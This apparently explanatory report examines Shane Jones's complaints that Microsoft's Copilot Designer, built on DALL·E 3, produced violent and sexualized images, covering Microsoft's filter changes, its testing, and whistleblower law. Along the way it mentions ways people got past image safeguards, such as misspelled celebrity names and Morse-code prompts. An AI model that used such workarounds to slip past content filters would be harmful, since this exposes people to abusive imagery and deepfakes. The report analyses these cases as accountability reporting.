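CNBC, which broke the story of the March letters, used the standard version of the tool to recreate almost every scenario Jones had described, according to Engadget. The prompt "pro-choice" produced images of demons feasting on infants and of Darth Vader holding a drill to a baby's head. "Car accident" produced images of sexualized women alongside violent crashes. This is the best evidence for his second claim, because people outside Microsoft got these results with the same product everybody else used.

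CNBC had reported pictures of Elsa, from Disney's *Frozen*, in front of wrecked buildings in Gaza and in an Israeli army uniform. Roth's *Microsoft AI engineer warns FTC about Copilot Designer safety concerns* reported that The Verge was able to make similar ones. Users presumably have to ask for Elsa in these scenes, so The Verge's test shows only that the filters allowed a company's character in a political scene, not that the tool adds such things unprompted.

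Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware came closer to testing the claim about ordinary prompts. In an opinion piece, he described entering "Jewish boss" several times and getting almost nothing but stereotypical ultra-Orthodox men, some menacing and some playing with money. One had pointed ears and an evil grin and sat with a monkey. In earlier tests, the phrase "video game plumber" alone had produced a copyrighted character.

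Nobody reported how often any of this happened. Jones wrote that the sexualized women appeared in "some of the pictures", and he kept an archive of 200 images but didn't say how many he had made. His tests therefore show that ordinary prompts could produce these images, but not how likely a typical user was to get one. Even a small chance matters for a free product on this scale. Image Creator had made over a billion pictures by October 2023, so a fault affecting one in 100,000 would have produced over 10,000 bad ones.

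### How far the system card supports him

In his February post and both March letters, Jones quoted the same passage from OpenAI's system card as proof that the companies had known about the problem. In the passage, OpenAI describes suggestive pictures appearing in response to innocent requests. Its example prompts are as harmless as "car accident", and one asks for a person enjoying a picnic in the park, with snacks on a checkered blanket.

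But the passage describes "DALL·E-early", a version from before the public release. Jones left out the next part, where OpenAI reports that its remedy cut such images to 0.7% in an adversarial test. The card shows that OpenAI knew about the tendency before the launch. Microsoft very probably knew too, since OpenAI thanks Microsoft's Bing and safety teams for their help with safe deployment. The evidence that the problem persisted, as Jones told the board it had, comes from his own images and CNBC's, not from the card.

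The 0.7% figure doesn't refute him either. Microsoft has never said whether Copilot Designer included OpenAI's fix. If it didn't, the tool could have behaved more like the early version. The passage also covers only sexual content, so it doesn't support his complaints about "pro choice" or children with guns.

### His comparisons with ChatGPT and Gemini

O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* that Jones said the "core issue" was in OpenAI's model, but that ChatGPT's own safeguards already dealt with many of the problems. Geoffrey Fowler's test of McDuffie's prompt was consistent with this. A plausible explanation is that a two-word prompt like "car accident" leaves the model to invent nearly the whole scene, while ChatGPT first writes a fuller description, which leaves the model less to invent.

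Jones's March account of ChatGPT's safeguards is slightly at odds with his December letter, in which he wanted DALL·E 3 withdrawn from OpenAI's products as well and said that filters added later were not enough. Both views can be held if the model is at fault and good filters hide most of the damage. But if ChatGPT's safeguards worked as well as he said in March, the case for withdrawing the model everywhere is weaker, and Microsoft's lack of equivalent protection is harder to excuse. ChatGPT's safeguards also had gaps. Jones later found that requests in Morse code produced images that ChatGPT would have refused to make if asked in English. According to *Shane Jones*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, OpenAI publicly thanked him for that report and had also met him to discuss his concerns.

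Jones also compared Microsoft with Google, which suspended its Gemini chatbot's images of people in February 2024 after it produced historically false pictures, including people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. He told the board that Google had acted immediately and that Microsoft should "lead, not follow or fall behind". Google stopped only pictures of people, while Jones was asking Microsoft to withdraw a whole product. A similar pause at Microsoft would still have kept women out of the "car accident" pictures and prevented the pictures of teenagers with rifles.

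### The argument over internal channels

Microsoft's main criticism of Jones was that he should have used its "robust internal reporting channels" so that it could test his concerns before he went public. Jones replied on the evening of 30 January that he had used them, and gave GeekWire the message closing his case. Microsoft later added to its statement that it had encouraged him to report to OpenAI because the flaw concerned an OpenAI product. That largely confirms his account that he used the internal channel and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI.

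Microsoft had a better argument on timing. Jones published his open letter 13 days after his first report and five days after writing to OpenAI, whereas security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they reveal it. But the delay is mainly meant to keep attackers from learning how a flaw works, and Jones had kept the technique to himself. This criticism was weaker by March, because he had also written to the Office of Responsible AI, posted to colleagues and met the product's managers.

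### Whether his flaw was behind the Swift images

In January Jones called the Swift deepfakes "an example of the type of abuse" he had been concerned about. Roth went further and wrote that Copilot Designer had generated them, which nobody has established.

No public evidence connects the flaw Jones reported to the Swift deepfakes. His December letter mentions violent pictures and harm to children, but not celebrities or sexual images. The trick 404 Media tested relied on altering a famous person's name, and Jones never said his technique involved names. If his technique was the same, Microsoft's denial is hard to explain, because the trick worked when 404 Media tested it.

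Jones's warning came three weeks before the first explicit image of Swift appeared on 4chan, and he was right that people would exploit weak filters. By then, the extremist pictures and McDuffie's reports in October had already given Microsoft reason to expect this.

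## What Microsoft changed, and what became of Jones's requests

Microsoft tightened restrictions on its image tools twice in early 2024, first in late January after 404 Media's reports about the Swift images, and again in early March after Jones's letters. Both times it confirmed making changes but gave few details. Jones had wanted it to withdraw the product, but it never did. Since then it has moved Bing Image Creator from DALL·E 3 to its own image models and has published more about how it tests them.

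### The January and March changes

On Friday 26 January, a spokesperson told 404 Media that Microsoft was investigating and would take "appropriate action". The spokesperson said the company's code of conduct banned adult and non-consensual intimate content, and that users who repeatedly tried to make it could lose access. Within days Microsoft had added protections to Designer, but it didn't say whether it had blocked more names, adjusted a classifier or done something else. It had good reason to keep those details from people who were holding contests to beat its filters. But it also didn't publish failure rates from before and after the change, which would have helped outsiders judge the fix without helping anyone get round it.

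The March changes were easier to see. By Friday 8 March, Copilot Designer was refusing the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis, according to Neowin, citing new tests by CNBC. The technology site Stuff got the same result with the same phrases. The tool also refused the misspelling "pro choce", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*. So Microsoft had either listed likely variants or used a filter that also catches small changes in spelling. In January, 404 Media's trick with altered names had got past Microsoft's earlier filter.

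The notice for these phrases told users that the system had flagged the prompt automatically and that further violations might lead to suspension. Requests for children or teenagers with assault rifles instead got a first-person apology that cited "my ethical principles and Microsoft's policies". Microsoft didn't explain the difference, but the apology sounds like Copilot's language model, while the notice reads like a fixed message from a filter. If so, people who skipped the chatbot and typed directly into the Image Creator page may not have had the same protection.

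Jones described the "pro choice" and rifle prompts to his colleagues on 14 February. Microsoft blocked the prompts the week CNBC published its story, which suggests that publicity influenced the company more than his reports did, although Microsoft may already have been working on a fix.

After Microsoft's changes, the prompt "car accident", Jones's main example, still produced violent scenes, including bodies with "mutated faces", and CNBC could still make a picture of Disney's Elsa in front of wrecked buildings. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) concluded that Microsoft had blocked some specific requests while other problems continued. Microsoft told CNBC that it was adding controls to "mitigate misuse of the system", although Jones's complaint about "car accident" was not about misuse.

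### What blocking a phrase does

Blocking "pro choice" was quick and required no change to the model, and it stopped people from getting images of demons eating infants by typing those words. But it also stops a student from using the phrase to make a poster for a debate, or a campaign group from using it to design a leaflet. The block on "pro life" does the same to the other side, and the block on "four twenty" also affects prompts where the phrase means a date or a time of day.

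Blocking the phrases doesn't change the model's associations. Someone who describes a rally for abortion rights in other words may get the same demons unless another filter catches them. The published tests after the change used the blocked phrases and one misspelling, so they don't show how often this happened. In *Troubling images plague Microsoft’s Copilot*, Nover described a cycle in which people discover the worst outputs, the company tightens its rules, and users push against the new limits.

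Blocking the prompt "car accident" is harder to justify, because neither word is objectionable and a road safety campaign or an insurance company might want such a picture. This may be why Microsoft did not block it, though the company gave no reason.

Checking the finished image could avoid much of this overblocking, because the check can block a picture of a demon without also blocking one of a peaceful demonstration. But someone has to train it to recognize each kind of image it should block. OpenAI's classifier for racy images wasn't designed to find demons, and an insulting picture is harder to define than a nude one. OpenAI's tests showed that output checks also block some acceptable images and miss some harmful ones.

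In the December letter attached to *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, Jones wrote that he wanted OpenAI to address the cause, probably by retraining the model. If retraining weakened the model's link between abortion rights and horror, it would help however a prompt was worded and in every product that used the model. But retraining is slow and expensive, and Microsoft could not decide on its own to retrain DALL·E 3, because it was OpenAI's model. Retraining can also create new faults, like the bias against images of women that came from filtering DALL·E 2's training data.

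Withdrawing the tool would have stopped its useful images as well as its harmful ones. Jones proposed withdrawing it temporarily, so the loss of useful images would have depended on how long the repairs took. Keeping the tool online while improving the output checks would have been reasonable if only a tiny share of its images were harmful, but Microsoft had published no failure rate to show this, and it was promoting the tool as suitable for children.

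### The NewsGuard test

Microsoft did publish a failure rate for Designer two months later, but for a different problem. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) describes a test in which NewsGuard, an organization that rates the reliability of news sources, prompted Designer for pictures supporting well-known false stories about politics, international affairs and elections. Of the 275 images Designer produced, 12% contained problematic content.

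Microsoft then improved its prompt blocking, its content filters and its system message (the standing instructions that guide the tool). It re-entered the prompts that had produced problematic images and reported that 3.6% of the new images were problematic.

It is unclear what the 3.6% is a share of. Read literally, it is a share of the images from the repeated prompts, which would mean Microsoft had fixed over 96% of the failures. But 3.6% is also almost exactly 10 out of the original total of 275. If Microsoft was using that total, failures fell from about 33 to 10, or by about 70%.

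Either way, Microsoft was retesting the prompts it had just tried to fix, so the result is weak evidence of how Designer would handle new ones. Microsoft did not say how many legitimate requests the stricter filters refused. The test covered political falsehoods, not sexual deepfakes or the images Jones complained about.

The report also says that by the end of 2023, Designer was automatically attaching Content Credentials to its images. If a Swift picture was made with Designer in January 2024, the original file should therefore have carried Microsoft's signed record, unless someone had removed it.

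### The models in use today

In early 2025 Microsoft still used OpenAI's models for nearly all Bing and Copilot images, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s MAI-Image-2 enters the top three AI image generators in the world* (2026). That August it gave Bing Image Creator users a second OpenAI model to choose from (Microsoft's *Bing Image Creator adds GPT-4o alongside DALL-E3*). It added its first in-house image model in November (Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025)) and began rolling out MAI-Image-2 in March 2026. Later in 2026 Microsoft said that Image Creator was "100% in-house by default" and ran on MAI Image 2.5 (Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash*).

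"By default" doesn't rule out other models, and in August 2026 the product page, Microsoft's *Bing Image Creator*, still listed DALL·E 3 as an option. The page doesn't seem fully up to date, since its introduction offers MAI-Image-2e while its instructions refer to the older MAI-Image-1. DALL·E 3 was therefore probably still available nearly three years after its launch, but it is uncertain whether users can select it now. It is also unclear which model Designer uses. The MAI Image 2.5 announcement lists several products that run on Microsoft's models, including PowerPoint and OneDrive, but not Designer.

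Microsoft has since released two newer versions. The latest, MAI Image 2.7, came out in November 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft Launches MAI Image 2.7 Among Seven In-House Models at Ignite* (2026), which says the company is building its own models to save money. Microsoft says that switching from an OpenAI model cut processing costs in PowerPoint by up to 84%, which is consistent with that motive. No published evidence connects the switch with Jones's complaints.

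Microsoft is now responsible for more of the system, because it chooses both the training data and the filters for Image Creator's default model. In December 2023, the company could tell Jones to take his report to OpenAI because OpenAI had made the model.

### How Microsoft tests its own models

Microsoft now describes its filters more fully than it did in 2024. Its undated paper *Addressing AI and child sexual exploitation and abuse risks* lists checks on prompts, classifiers for finished images, system messages and account suspensions. It also presents prompt transformation as a safeguard, which Microsoft had not done in February 2024. The paper covers Microsoft's AI products in general and does not specify which of these safeguards Designer has.

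The most detailed account is a case study of MAI-Image-1 in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The developers first removed material such as explicit violence and child abuse from the training data. They then tested the model without filters and found that it could still produce some harmful images, particularly when testers worded prompts to get round its limits. Next they switched on the prompt and image filters, tested again with hostile prompts, and added detectors for the cases that got through. This process is close to the full review that Jones had asked OpenAI for.

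The last step dealt with a problem like the one Jones found with "car accident". The developers noticed that the model might add children to a scene when the user hadn't asked for them, as with "people jumping on a trampoline". This could put children into pictures where their presence was a concern, so Microsoft made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would wrongly block some harmless images. This overblocking is easier to defend than the blocking of "pro choice", because the possible harm is more serious and the filter doesn't block a whole political subject.

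For MAI-Image-2, staff looked through more than 2,000 generated images and found a "very small number" that were potentially harmful, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. A sample this size can reveal common faults but not rare ones. A fault that affects one image in 100,000 has about a 98% chance of not appearing in 2,000 images.

The case study gives no detection or false-alarm rates. OpenAI's 2023 system card remains more informative on this point. The case study lists nudity among the main risks the developers considered, but not sexual images of real people. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) names public figures as a common risk. It also says that image models should be "assumed to be able to produce harmful or unexpected content", and that the new model is broadly as safe as its predecessor, but gives no numbers.

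According to Image Creator's product page, celebrities and living artists can ask Microsoft to limit images associated with their names. The page doesn't explain whether the limits also apply to altered spellings or descriptions that leave the name out. People who aren't famous don't appear to have the same option.

There appears to be no public independent test of the safeguards now in Image Creator or Designer. Microsoft says it used a public benchmark for MAI-Image-1 and has hired outside firms to test its AI products, but it hasn't published their results for these tools. *MAI-Image-2* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades Microsoft's public summary of the training data for one of the new models, but does not test which images the model would produce.

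### The outcome of each request

Jones made different requests to OpenAI, Microsoft's managers, its board, lawmakers and the FTC. Few have a known outcome.

| Request | Made to | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend DALL·E 3 | OpenAI's board | DALL·E 3 remained available |
| Take Copilot Designer offline until fixed | Microsoft's managers | Refused |
| Warn users about harmful images | Microsoft's managers | Not done by March 2024; a general caution now appears on the product page |
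| Rate the Android app "Mature 17+" | Microsoft's managers | Not done by March 2024; no later change is public |
| Investigate CELA's demand that he delete his letter | Microsoft's board | None public |
| Investigate the marketing of AI products without disclosing known risks | Microsoft's board | None public |
| Review how Microsoft handles AI incident reports | Microsoft's board | No review is public, but the process has changed |
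| Help educate the public about the risks | FTC | Receipt confirmed; no action is public |
| Set up a government system for reporting AI risks | Lawmakers | None known to have followed from his letter |

Microsoft tells users in an FAQ answer on the product page that they "may still see unexpected results". This falls well short of the warnings Jones wanted in the product itself.

The FTC told the Associated Press that it had received Jones's letter but declined to comment further, Fortune reported. Jones had not asked for enforcement, so the lack of a known case doesn't mean that the agency investigated and cleared Microsoft.

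Microsoft's handling of reports has changed the most. In 2025 its security response centre, which investigates reported flaws, received over 11,000 submissions and opened more than 600 full AI safety or security cases. Its classification system now covers harmful content as well as security flaws, and 13% of the cases fell under "AI-derived harm". In 2023 Microsoft turned away both Jones and McDuffie because their reports didn't fit its categories for security problems. A similar report should now have a better chance of being considered, though Microsoft still classified 28% of cases as "not a vulnerability", and it is unclear how many of those involved harmful images.

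Microsoft also gave employees a new way to raise concerns in November 2025, when it added a "Trusted Technology Review" to its internal portal for reporting misconduct, according to GeekWire. Employees can use it anonymously, and the company's policy against retaliation applies (Neowin's *Microsoft now lets employees raise concerns anonymously*). The change followed a controversy over an Israeli military unit's use of Microsoft's cloud service to track Palestinians' phone calls, so it wasn't a response to Jones. By mid-2026 Microsoft had also updated its whistleblower policy to address AI. Both changes are internal, and neither provides the independent investigations Jones asked the board for.

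### Whether whistleblower law would protect him

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the best-known US law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, but it would probably not cover a complaint like Jones's. It protects employees whose work at a frontier AI developer includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, whereas Jones tested DALL·E 3 in his free time. The law mainly covers warnings about catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sexualized or violent pictures don't meet that definition. Jones also appears to have been based in Washington state, where a California employment law may not have helped him.

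SB 53 also protects employees who report violations of the act, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on each report. Jones had complained that Microsoft's responsible AI office gave him neither a tracking number nor a response date. But developers must provide the channel and updates only to employees the law covers.

Older whistleblower laws might have offered him more protection. Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that state and federal protections have existed for decades but vary greatly in how well they work. Many protect people who report suspected lawbreaking. Jones could have argued that Microsoft violated the federal ban on deceptive marketing by calling the tool safe for children while knowing otherwise. His letters come close to this argument but don't accuse Microsoft of breaking any particular law.

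As far as is publicly known, Jones hasn't had to rely on any of these laws. AIWI reports in its undated case study that he still works at Microsoft as a principal software engineering manager and tests AI products in his spare time. After OpenAI thanked him for reporting the Morse code flaw, Jones said that OpenAI valued the work of independent researchers and had acted on his feedback.
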